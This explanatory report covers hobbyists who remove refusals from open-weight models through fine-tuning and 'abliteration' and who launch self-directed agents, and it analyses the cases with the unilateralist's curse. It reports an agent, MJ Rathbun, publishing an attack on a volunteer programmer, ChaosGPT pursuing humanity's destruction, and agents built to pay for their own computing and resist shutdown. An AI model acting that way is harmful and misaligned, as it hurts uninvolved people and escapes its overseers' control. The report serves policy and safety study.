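# Hobbyists who removed AI safety training or launched autonomous agents on their own

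## Open weights, safety training and self-directed agents

Since 2019, private individuals have released AI systems on their own initiative. The earliest copied a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) that its maker had withheld. Later ones took models that companies had trained to refuse harmful requests, removed that behavior and published the modified versions. Others launched software agents that pursue a goal without a person approving each step. They did not ask the people who might be affected, and in most cases they were not required to ask anyone.

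Removing a model's safety training or launching an autonomous agent matters more if nobody can undo it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model it served through ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter users, feed their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, and that night they changed the chatbot's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Users didn't have to do anything, because the model ran on OpenAI's servers.

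In August of the same year, OpenAI published another model, gpt-oss-120b, as a file anyone could download. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned on the day of release that determined attackers could retrain the model to get past its refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two episodes and puts the file's downloads from one site at over 3 million a month. If someone finds a fault like April's in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI can publish a better file and hope that people switch, but it can't change or withdraw the copies they already have.

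### What is in the file

A language model is a network of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, or parameter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a long series of corrections in which the model makes a mistake and the training program adjusts the weights to make that mistake less likely. The finished weights and a small amount of code to run them make up the model.

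Copying a model's weights costs far less than training the model. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of computing time on specialised chips to train gpt-oss-120b, which has 116.8 billion parameters. Its weights take up about 61 gigabytes, so they fit on an ordinary portable drive. The smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory.

An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and change. Although people often call these models open source, most are only partly open because their developers don't release the training data or training code. The files spread through hosts, which are platforms that store and distribute models or code. Two large hosts are Hugging Face for models and GitHub for code.

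Companies and researchers have good reasons to publish weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists several: outsiders can check a developer's claims about its model, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and speakers of languages that big companies neglect can adapt a model to their needs. Bengio and colleagues note that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so without published weights most of the world could use such models only on the terms of the few firms that can afford to build them. All of these benefits depend on people being able to alter the weights without permission, which also allowed hobbyists to remove refusals.

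### What safety training adds, and why it comes off

Developers first train a model for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples of text, from which it learns most of what it will ever know. Further rounds of training then shape how it behaves. Safety training is the part of these later rounds that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to refuse requests for illicit advice, among many other things. Safety training is imperfect even when nobody tampers with it. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a radio report from WYSU, describes chatbots answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

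Safety training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge, without removing that knowledge. Casper and colleagues point out that developers find it hard to remove knowledge once a model has absorbed it. Refusals are much easier to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which reviews the experiments on this, describes such safety behaviour as shallow and says it takes few resources to reverse when the weights are available. Anyone who downloads the weights can change the same numbers the company adjusted during safety training.

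Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, which shifts its parameters so that it behaves more like those examples. Refusal ablation, which hobbyists call "abliteration", is editing the parameters directly to suppress refusals. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that a third party has changed in either way so that it seldom or never refuses.

People also fine-tune models for ordinary tasks such as drafting contracts or taking medical notes, and Tse and colleagues warn that this can accidentally weaken safeguards, even when the training examples are harmless. If a published model refuses less than its original, that alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone intended it. Most of the hobbyists in question, however, made their intent clear by putting "uncensored" or "abliterated" in the model's name.

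Besides safety training, a company that runs a chatbot has filters, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. These help little once the model is on someone else's computer, because the user can leave them switched off.

An uncensored model answers questions that the original would have declined, but it is no more capable, so how dangerous its answers are depends on what the original knew. To measure this danger before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI retrained the model for harmful work in biology and hacking, using the company's own best methods. It concluded that even this version stayed below the level of capability it labels "High". On most of the biological tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the same score. These results are a reason to doubt that every uncensored model is a new danger, but they come from a company judging its own product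 and cover one model in mid-2025. They are weak evidence about models released later, because in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can withstand hostile fine-tuning ten times better than defences that developers add afterwards. According to Casper and colleagues, it seems to work for whole fields of science and engineering, which the model never learns, but not for simple tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. A company may thus be able to publish a model that lacks knowledge of a dangerous branch of biology, but it cannot at present publish one that will keep refusing harmful requests however users modify it. These researchers think that enough further training will remove any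 safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make removal tedious.

### How a self-directed agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. A self-directed agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. The agent's operator is the person who sets it up and runs it.

The program works in a loop. The operator writes a goal, and the program sends it to the model, which returns a plan and a first step, such as searching the web, running code or posting a message. The program carries out that step and sends the result back to the model, which revises the plan and generates the next step. This continues until the model marks the goal as met, the money runs out or somebody stops the program.

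Hobbyists took up this design in spring 2023. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) traces it to Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh who uploaded Auto-GPT to GitHub on 30 March. Auto-GPT and its imitators joined GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to a tool for chaining requests together and a database that served as memory. In Seattle, the investor Yohei Nakajima wrote a simpler program, BabyAGI. His original version did not act on its own answers, but other developers added that ability within weeks. Nakajima told Kahn he was surprised that they were running his code at all.

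Several of the later cases involve OpenClaw, a free agent program that runs on the operator's own computer. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, one user describes it as a set of written instructions, a connector to the operator's accounts and tools, and a timer. The timer is the main difference from a chatbot. *The Lobster in the Machine*, from the United Nations University, explains that the agent wakes every 30 minutes by default, reads a checklist and decides whether anything needs doing. Incoming messages can also wake it. The agent can therefore keep running while its operator is asleep or has lost interest.

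freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists what readers need to run an agent: a key to a company's model, a messaging account and a machine that stays on. The model's owner charges for each request, and an agent running in a loop makes a great many. In 2023 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that the most immediate risk from these programs was a large accidental bill, though he also found it easy to imagine versions that would be difficult to control.

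### What an operator can stop and a publisher cannot

After a modified model is released, its publisher can delete the page and a host can ban the file, and both steps help somewhat. Bengio and colleagues think removal by a host is a significant barrier for casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy that somebody saved or uploaded elsewhere. The publisher also can't track the file, since a model running on a private computer sends the publisher no data. People can use an altered model without the skill needed to alter it, so, as Tse and colleagues observe, a single modification can give many users a model with weakened safeguards.

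Several parties can cut off a running agent by withdrawing something it depends on. The operator can switch off the machine or cancel the API key, the company that owns the model can refuse further requests, and a platform can suspend the account the agent posts from. An operator who has second thoughts can therefore usually stop the agent, whereas someone who has published model weights cannot take them back.

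Some agents are harder to shut down than others. An agent that runs on a downloaded model needs no company's key, so no company can stop it by revoking one. An agent that holds its own money could in principle pay for its own computing, and its operator may have built it to do so. Switching an agent off also doesn't undo what it has already posted, sent or spent. Because Auto-GPT's code was public, Richards could have stopped his own copy at any time but not the copies that strangers were running.

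The difference matters for the unilateralist's curse, the argument that when each of several well-meaning people can act alone, someone will act more often than is best. If the most optimistic of them is wrong to publish a model file, the release cannot be undone.

### Who counts as a hobbyist

Hobbyists here are individuals and very small groups who can act without anyone else's approval, regardless of their skill or income. Some are professional programmers, and a few earned a good deal from what they did. Their actions are called lone acts, meaning acts that one person takes without the agreement of the others they affect. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b does not count, because a company with a safety review made that decision.

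Some cases sit on the border:

- Founders and investors. Richards ran a small software company and Nakajima was a partner in a venture capital firm, but each seems to have posted his code as a personal experiment. Sigil Wen, who released the Automaton agent software, is a harder case, since the release also promoted his own start-up.
- Artists. Andy Ayrey, who created the chatbot Truth Terminal, presented it partly as a work of art.
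- Grant-funded developers. Eric Hartford, who published some of the first well-known uncensored models, later received a grant from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

All of them count as hobbyists here because the decision to release was their own. Outside money or a business may have influenced some of these decisions, which affects how much evidence those cases provide about private motives.

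### The cases in order of date

- **June 2019:** Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announces that he has copied GPT-2, a language model whose largest version OpenAI is holding back as too risky, and then decides not to publish.
- **August 2019:** Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, publish a copy of their own.
- **March 2023:** Richards uploads Auto-GPT. Nakajima's BabyAGI appears at about the same time.
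- **April 2023:** An anonymous operator starts ChaosGPT, a version of Auto-GPT whose goals include destroying humanity.
- **May 2023:** Hartford publishes WizardLM-Uncensored.
- **2024:** Hobbyists begin to publish models altered by refusal ablation.
- **2024:** Ayrey gives Truth Terminal an account on the social network X, where by October it is promoting a cryptocurrency.
- **February 2026:** MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw, publishes an attack on a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code.
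- **February 2026:** Wen releases Automaton, software for agents that are supposed to earn the money for their own computing.
- **May 2026:** WYSU reports that new tools have put refusal ablation within reach of people with no special training.

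## The unilateralist's curse and what a case must show

When many people can each carry out the same act alone, their mistakes in judging it don't cancel out. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They assume that everyone involved wants what is best for all and that nobody is biased towards acting. Harmful acts still happen too often in their model, because whoever overrates the act goes ahead, and the people who judged it correctly can't prevent it.

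One of their historical examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have brought some in. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England to hunt, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits "could do little harm". After he released them, their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, and it made no difference how many of his neighbours had refrained from importing rabbits.

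### How the highest estimate decides

Suppose that any one of N people can carry out an act without the others. None of them knows the act's true total value to everyone. Each person estimates that value with some error and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

Now suppose the act is in truth harmful, and let p be the chance that one person's error is large enough to make it look beneficial. That person holds back with probability 1 − p. All N people hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore

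1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose an act has a true value of −1, and people's errors in judging it follow a normal bell curve with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of an error) of 1. A person will mistake the act for a beneficial one only if their error is greater than +1, so one person deciding alone would do the harmful thing 16% of the time. If five people are able to act, the chance that at least one does so is 58%. If a hundred are able to, someone almost certainly will, because the chance that all of them hold back is about 3 in 100 million.

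Each person in the group of a hundred is at least as careful as the person deciding alone. Together they are much better informed, since the average of their estimates would be very close to −1. But the outcome depends only on the highest estimate, which will typically be about +1.5. Economists call the same pattern in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overrates an item wins it and so tends to overpay.

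A good act goes undone only if all N people are too pessimistic about it at once, which becomes less likely as N grows. A large group whose members can each act alone therefore seldom misses a good opportunity but often takes a bad one.

People could protect the group by requiring more than a barely positive estimate before they act. To keep the risk that someone in a group of a hundred takes an act worth −1 at 5%, each person would have to keep their own risk near 0.05%, which means acting only on an estimate above about 2.3. The table also gives the threshold for smaller groups. Its third column does not assume that people's errors are independent.

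| People able to act | Chance that someone acts, independent errors | Chance that someone acts, half of the error variance shared | Estimate each must reach to keep the group's risk at 5% (independent errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 1.3 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 84% | 2.3 |

When a hundred people are judging an act, a bar of 2.3 rarely stops a good one. If the act were worth +1, about one person in ten would still estimate its value above 2.3, so somebody would almost always go ahead. But someone who uses that bar because they believe 99 others are weighing the same act, when nobody else is, will pass up nine out of ten acts worth +1.

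### What changes when people share their mistakes

Hobbyists who modify models read the same forums, try the same models and learn from one another, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. In a note to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) accept that real people have overlapping information and don't know how many others are in their position.

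If a hundred people had the same information and made the same error, they would behave like one person, and the harmful act in the example would happen 16% of the time. In real groups, people's errors fall somewhere between identical and independent. This overlap weakens the curse, though not by much in a large group. When half the variance of each person's error comes from a source they all share, the risk is 41% for five people and 84% for a hundred.

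Shared mistakes also make the curse harder to correct, because people who share a mistake can't expose it by asking each other. If ten developers all took their view of the risks from one blog post, their agreement is little more informative than a single opinion, and someone who consults them will become more confident without having learned much.

A whole community may also be too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues treat that as a separate fault, because a typical estimate that is too high would mislead even a single person deciding alone. So if nearly everyone in a position to publish a model wrongly thought it was a good idea, the curse does not explain the release, since a vote among the community's members would have produced the same result.

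### A test for real cases

A lone act that turned out badly isn't an example of the curse just for that reason. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigns for the welfare of AI systems, breaks the original definition into separate conditions and checks them one at a time. The same can be done for people who publish models or launch agents. A case fits the argument fully if it meets five conditions:

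1. Several people can act. If only one person has the skill and the access, there is no most optimistic member of a group, just one person who may be right or wrong. The number can also change. Better tools have made refusal ablation possible for people with no training, which raises N without anyone deciding that it should rise.
2. One is enough. The act takes effect whether or not anyone else cooperates. Publishing weights meets this condition very clearly, since nobody can recall the copies. Launching an agent meets it less fully, because the company that owns the model can cut the agent off. Bostrom and colleagues expect a milder form of the curse where others can undo an act, since undoing it takes effort and the damage may come before anyone notices.
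3. Others bear the effects without agreeing to them. A person who runs an uncensored model at home and keeps it there is taking a risk mostly on their own account. Acting alone can even be a good arrangement, the digital minds essay points out, when the actor bears the costs and everyone gets the benefits.
4. The actors mean well. In the model they disagree only about facts. Someone who acts for money or attention may do harm for a simpler reason, although such private rewards can also add to the curse by tilting an honest person's estimate.
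5. Their judgments err separately. The best evidence is a person who considered the same act, with much the same information, and held back.

The last condition is the hardest to document because people who decide against something rarely announce it. Connor Leahy, who said publicly in 2019 that he would withhold his copy of GPT-2, is an exception. Even the example of Austin's rabbits fits the test less well than it first seemed to. Bostrom and colleagues report that many people could have imported rabbits, but they don't name anyone who considered it and refrained, and a wish for some hunting is not quite a concern for the common good.

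A case that fails the test may still have been a reckless or malicious act, but the remedy is different. Telling someone who published a model for money that well-meaning people had held back won't help much. If everybody shared the same wrong belief, they needed information from outside their circle.

A case can meet all the conditions even if the act did no harm, because the curse concerns the odds beforehand, and a decision that was too risky when it was made can still turn out well. Nor does the curse establish whether one particular person made a difference, since when many people can act, someone else might have done the same thing a week later.

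### Whose consent was missing

The condition about other people's agreement needs care because someone acting alone in AI can lack the developer's consent, the host's consent or the consent of the people affected.

The developer is the company or group that trained the original model. When it publishes the weights under a licence that allows changes, it has in a sense agreed in advance even to changes it would dislike. In other cases it may have forbidden certain uses, but it can't easily enforce the ban on files that are already on other people's machines. The developer often has more control when its model runs a self-directed agent, because the agent has to keep sending the developer requests.

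The host can refuse to store a file or take it down later. If a host examined every model before making it public, the uploader would no longer be acting entirely alone, because the host would also have to approve the release. But there are several hosts, and an uploader rejected by one can try another. The most permissive host therefore decides, and the same problem recurs among hosts. Bostrom and colleagues describe the same problem with national laws, where if everyone defers to their own government, the country with the most favourable view of an initiative is the one most likely to allow it.

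The consent that matters for the curse is that of the people affected, meaning those who would suffer if the act went wrong. A hobbyist can comply with the developer's licence and the host's rules and still impose a risk on strangers without asking them. Someone can also break the controlling organisation's rules in a way that the wider public welcomes.

The people affected are also the hardest to consult. The volunteer programmer whom the agent MJ Rathbun attacked in February 2026 could be identified only afterwards. A stranger's misuse of an uncensored model might harm a large and unknown group of people. Someone thinking of publishing such a model can't get consent from all of them, but can consider what they would probably say, or whether some institution is entitled to speak for them.

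### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a rule, the principle of conformity, for anyone in this position who acts out of concern for the common good. Each person should become less likely to act alone, to the point where the group would no longer act too often if everyone followed the rule. Roughly, people should hold back unless the group's judgment supports the act.

The principle also applies when every member of a group has a veto. The most pessimistic member then decides, and good initiatives fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of five governments can stop a resolution. Requiring unanimous agreement before anyone publishes a model would therefore block too many good releases instead of allowing too many harmful ones.

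They offer three ways of following the principle. The most direct is deliberation, in which the people able to act share their information and reasoning before anyone decides. This can help a lot even without full agreement. In the digital minds essay, ten organisations each misjudge a difficult question 10% of the time, so there is a 65% chance that at least one of them makes a harmful move. If internal and external criticism lowers each one's error rate to 3%, that chance falls to about 26%. But deliberation requires people to know who the others are, and it may be self-defeating when the information itself is dangerous. Hobbyists who discuss in public whether a method is safe to reveal may reveal it in the process.

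People who can't consult anyone can adjust their own estimate of an act's value by asking what the act would be worth if their estimate were the highest in the group and everyone else had decided against it. The answer is lower than their first estimate because the others' decisions would be evidence that the act is a bad idea. Experienced bidders at auctions make a similar adjustment when they offer less than they think an item is worth. In one version of the model, where acts are as likely to be good as bad and are mostly of moderate size, the best policy is to act only on an estimate above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. These thresholds are lower than those in the table because this calculation also includes the good acts that caution would prevent. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do the calculation in practice, because real decisions seldom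 come with numerical values.

The third method is deference, in which people can still believe the act is a good idea but leave the decision to someone else. Almost any fixed rule for who decides would work. If only the tallest person able to act were allowed to decide, the curse would disappear, because height is unrelated to optimism. More plausibly, people can defer to existing laws and customs or hold a majority vote. If they can't hold a vote, they can imagine one and act only if they think it would pass. A majority vote does very well in the model because it follows the middle estimate instead of the highest.

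Scientists have sometimes deferred in this way without any law requiring it. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They kept to the pause until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they settled on guidelines.

Those microbiologists could find one another and meet. Hobbyists who modify models often work under pseudonyms and in different countries, and new ones keep joining. Of the methods above, a hobbyist can rely only on the two that one person can use alone, which are setting a higher bar for acting and imagining how the group would vote.

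An imagined vote also requires deciding who gets to vote. Counting only people capable of the act is simple, but Bostrom and colleagues see two problems with it. It leaves out people who will bear the effects but can't do the act themselves, including those who could have learned how and chose not to because they thought it was wrong. Leaving out this second group is a serious problem for uncensored models, since most people who learn to remove refusals presumably see some value in doing so, and a vote among them would favor the optimistic view. Widening the vote has a drawback too, because outsiders may not have the technical knowledge to judge the risk.

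### Has acting alone done more good than harm?

Bostrom and colleagues raise the best-known objection themselves. They write that it is "not at all clear" that the world would be better off if people had followed the principle of conformity throughout history, since much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the study presumably thought it should stay secret, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against the leak. The 2013 version also discusses Galileo, who on this principle should perhaps have obeyed the Church, and calls the implication embarrassing.

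They give three replies. People may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. Ellsberg's case also looks different if people outside the government get a vote, because many of them would have supported the leak. And in earlier centuries, other pressures to conform may have been so strong that the curse was a useful counterweight. If so, its benefits were accidental and would end once those pressures faded, as they think may have happened in science since the Enlightenment.

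The 2013 version is more explicit about the principle's possible harms. Removing only the curse could make matters worse if strong pressures to conform still exist. The principle could also preserve unity in powerful groups, such as a criminal cartel whose members each believe they serve the common good.

Hornbein (2020), in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, builds on the concession, arguing that those pressures never went away. People still conform by reflex and stay loyal to their friends, and institutions still punish dissenters or deny them money and promotion. Hornbein argues that a general rule against acting alone would add another obstacle to progress, and gives examples including Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. Hornbein accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, call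 for caution, but says the dangers there are well known and anyone who wants restraint should have to name a specific harm.

That last demand seems fair, and it applies to critics of uncensored models too. The historical examples are less convincing as a defence of hobbyists. Tubman defied slaveholders and the law, but the people she led out of slavery had chosen to go with her, whereas someone who publishes an irreversible modification imposes a risk on people who haven't chosen it. One reader also objects, in a comment on the essay, that Galileo and the Church didn't share an idea of the common good, and neither did Ellsberg and his superiors, so neither case fits the model.

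Some commenters think modern technology is different because small groups can now cause irreversible, worldwide effects. Others reply that people in every age have said this about their own time. Lessons from 1633 or 1971 can't settle the dispute, because it depends on how much damage a particular model or agent can do. For hobbyists' releases so far, that is an empirical question.

### Institutions that already catch mistakes

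*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) accepts that the argument is correct and asks how often it matters. Many institutions already expect people to be too optimistic. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for testing. Many other laboratories are looking too, and this one may have been the most optimistic, but later trials exist to weed out bad drugs. Markets likewise encourage entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people consider worthless. Most of these ideas fail, but society gains from the few that succeed.

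On this account, people should worry about the curse where no such safeguard exists. Armstrong's examples are small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he says all three coincide in future artificial intelligence, as opposed to the systems of 2016. He thinks large technology companies need to be more careful than small ones, because regulators can more easily deal with a small company's product after the fact.

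He goes easier on small companies because somebody can correct their mistakes later, but nobody can recall a model file once people have copied it. So although a hobbyist is smaller than any company, one who publishes weights resembles his large company more than his small one, at least if the model is dangerous enough to matter. Someone who runs an agent on a company's model is closer to the drug researcher, because others can still step in, though perhaps late.

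### Would sensible people correct for it themselves?

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a further objection from game theory. It accepts the mathematics of the original paper but points out that the paper's actors are naive. They follow their first impression without considering what it would mean to be the only one acting.

The essay describes scientists who must each decide whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Each receives a private impression that is right 75% of the time. A scientist with a favourable impression affects the outcome only if nobody else publishes. If the others simply follow their impressions, their silence means that all of them received unfavourable ones, so she should conclude that hers is probably mistaken and she stays silent.

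But if everyone reasons like this, everyone stays silent whatever they think, so silence carries no information. Then she should trust her own impression after all, and the reasoning starts again. To avoid this loop, each scientist with a favourable impression should publish only some of the time. With 15 scientists, the right probability is about 15%, according to the essay.

By its formulas, if all 15 scientists naively follow their impressions, a harmful paper comes out 99% of the time. If they reason as described, that falls to about 43%, and they also fail to publish a beneficial paper about 18% of the time. They would do far better to talk to each other and vote, since a majority vote would be wrong in either direction less than 2% of the time.

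The evidence on whether people reason this way is mixed. The LessWrong essay cites research finding that firms bidding for federal leases corrected for the winner's curse impressively well. Such firms bid repeatedly and lose money when they get it wrong. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments that tested the unilateralist's version directly, with 1,518 participants. Some experiments used written scenarios and others used games with real choices. The participants included AI researchers, doctors, judges, elected policymakers and members of the public. Everyone able to impose an event had the same goal but different information.

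Participants usually acted too readily. They tended to go ahead when the act looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know something they didn't. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes held back from acts that looked worthwhile. This reduced excessive action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. A hobbyist who publishes under a pseudonym, believes many others could do the same and thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to feel that reluctance.

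## Publishing models that no longer refuse

In May 2023 the developer Eric Hartford published WizardLM-Uncensored, modified versions of a language model that a group at Microsoft had built. On the page for one of them, cognitivecomputations' *WizardLM-7B-Uncensored*, he said he wanted a model with no alignment built in, so that people could add any sort of alignment later. He warned that it had no guardrails and told users they were responsible for what they did with it, as they would be with a knife, a gun or a car.

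In 2024, uncensoring a model took technical knowledge more than money. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study by Bahrad Sokhansanj of Drexel University, cites a team that used technology available that year to strip most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Also in 2024, Andy Arditi and other researchers published the finding behind refusal ablation, which hobbyists soon adopted. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he still feels "a bit torn" about it (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026).

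Refusal ablation was cheap, but it required some understanding of a model's internals until late 2025, when Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released a free program that automated the work. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a job for a senior data scientist had become one for anybody with internet access and a $400 laptop. Alice's business depends on AI risks, so Schwartz isn't a neutral source, but journalists have checked his claim. According to The Insider, Financial Times reporters removed a Meta model's restrictions in under ten minutes without special hardware.

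By September 2026 people could use uncensored models without running them on their own laptops. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that lets customers query them through a web browser.

The number of new models rose as the work became easier. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of releases from January 2024 to early March 2026, found about 89 new uncensored models a month before Weidmann's program appeared and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of accounts that had published one grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. The program does not explain the whole increase, because it accounted for only a little over half of the later models. The other 155 or so a month, which people made in other ways or without recording how, still exceeded the earlier average.

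### How many there are

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for 18 terms that publishers use to label models as having no safeguards. Excluding image generators and other models that don't write text, the search found 8,608 repositories (pages that each store a model's files) from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025.

A keyword search like this misses modified models whose names contain none of the search terms, and it picks up some models that nobody has uncensored. The terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", so the results could include a model made for interactive fiction that still refuses requests. 10a Labs searched with a different list and found 17,727 repositories. A language model then sorted them and rejected 30% as irrelevant. Nobody checked that sorting by hand, so the remaining count of 12,360 is uncertain too.

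Of those 12,360, only 3,471 are original uncensored models, while 8,164 are copies compressed to run on ordinary computers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, searched more broadly than Sokhansanj by including terms such as "NSFW" and the names of mainstream models.

| Source | Time of count | What it counted on Hugging Face | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
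| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Text-model repositories matching any of 18 terms, copies included | 8,608 |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 2025 | Text models found through a wider set of searches | 17,104 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original uncensored models only | 3,471 |
| NPR, via WYSU | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated, as uncensored or with the name of Weidmann's program | over 6,500 |

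The NPR report carried by WYSU puts the number of abliterated models at about 6,000 in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. This tenfold rise under one label is good evidence of growth, even if some of it reflects publishers adopting a fashionable word. Sokhansanj's 2025 total of 8,608 doesn't imply a later decline, because that search also included models uncensored by other methods and roleplay models. The July figure doesn't show growth since May, because it covers more labels.

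Weidmann's figures are higher than the surveys suggest. According to The Insider, he told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had made more than 3,500 models with his program and downloaded them over 13 million times. The rates that 10a Labs reports imply only about 800 originals by early March. Production may have jumped in the spring, or his total may include copies.

Hugging Face held over 2 million models in September 2025, so the 8,608 models made up less than half of one percent. Sokhansanj traced 43.1 million downloads of them in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for one popular Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The number of users is unknown, because one person may download the same file many times and people can share copies with each other.

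A few accounts supply most of the downloads. The body of the study attributes 60.6% of them to the top five providers. The abstract attributes over 60% to the top 5% of providers, but this seems to be a slip, since 5% of the 1,303 accounts would be 65 and the top 20 alone had 85.8%. The largest account mainly repackages other people's models. Removing refusals is much less concentrated, and 61% of the accounts that 10a Labs identified as producers had published just one uncensored model.

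### What the models will answer

Sokhansanj tested whether the labels were accurate by giving 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. GPT-5 classified the answers. Its classifications of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's own hand judgments for 99.7% of a sample of 300 answers. If partial answers count as compliance, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%.

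The gap is too wide to be chance, but the two averages are rough. The 20 models were chosen to cover the main model families, favoring large and recent ones, and most were not compared with their own originals. The comparison group had only five models, one of which already complied with 39% of the prompts. The 80% average also means that models marketed as uncensored still refused, or failed to answer, about one request in five.

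Some prompts asked for things that would be dangerous anywhere, such as instructions for making methamphetamine or a script for defrauding elderly people. Others, such as a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence, were included because Chinese rules restrict the subject. Writing the poem counts as compliance just as writing the script does. But the political prompts do not explain the overall result, because compliance with requests for harmful instructions rose from almost nothing to more than 75%.

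A model that complies with a request may still lack the skill to carry it out. Young (2026) makes this point in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, citing an experiment in which removing refusals raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47% but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another experiment Young cites, modified coding models agreed to plant security flaws in software, but their size limited how often they succeeded.

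The compliance rate therefore shows how thoroughly a publisher has removed the refusals. The 50 prompts did not measure how much the original model knew or what a user could have found elsewhere.

### What a model loses with its refusals

Refusal ablation changes parameters that may also serve other functions, so it could make a model less capable. The loss on ordinary exam questions is slight. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports the scores of six models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Four scored a little higher after ablation, and the biggest change was a fall from 74.7% to 72.6%.

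The damage from ablation is easier to see on harder problems. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gave competition mathematics, graduate-level science and other difficult reasoning tasks to four models that work through a problem at length before answering. The models generally did worse after ablation, which the researchers took as a sign that refusal and general ability are partly entangled.

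Young tested more than 40 edited models on knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and writing code. Most performed almost as well as before they were edited, but a few did much worse, and one experimental version's score on a coding test fell by 53 percentage points. Someone who downloads an uncensored model from a stranger can't tell from its name how much ability it has lost.

Ablation can also change a model's decisions on matters unrelated to refusing. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) used a betting task on which the original models never refused in 10,800 decisions, so any change was a side effect. The ablated models bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in Google's Gemma family and 7.4 in Qwen. They also used fewer words of uncertainty when they criticised their own choices. The paper is a draft covering two model families, and the finding about wording came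 from an exploratory analysis. If the results hold up, a self-directed agent running on an ablated model will be more optimistic than one running on the original, as well as more obedient.

These losses are probably too small to deter anyone who wants conversation or answers to simple questions. They matter more for difficult technical work, where a dangerous user would most need help, although the better modified models seem to lose little there too.

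### How many people can act, and whether one is enough

At least 1,055 accounts have published an uncensored model of their own, and far more people could, so the condition that several people must be able to act is easily met. In a group of that size, one person's restraint has almost no effect on whether an uncensored version of a popular model appears, and it may not delay that version by much. According to The Insider, Weidmann said he had uncensored Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

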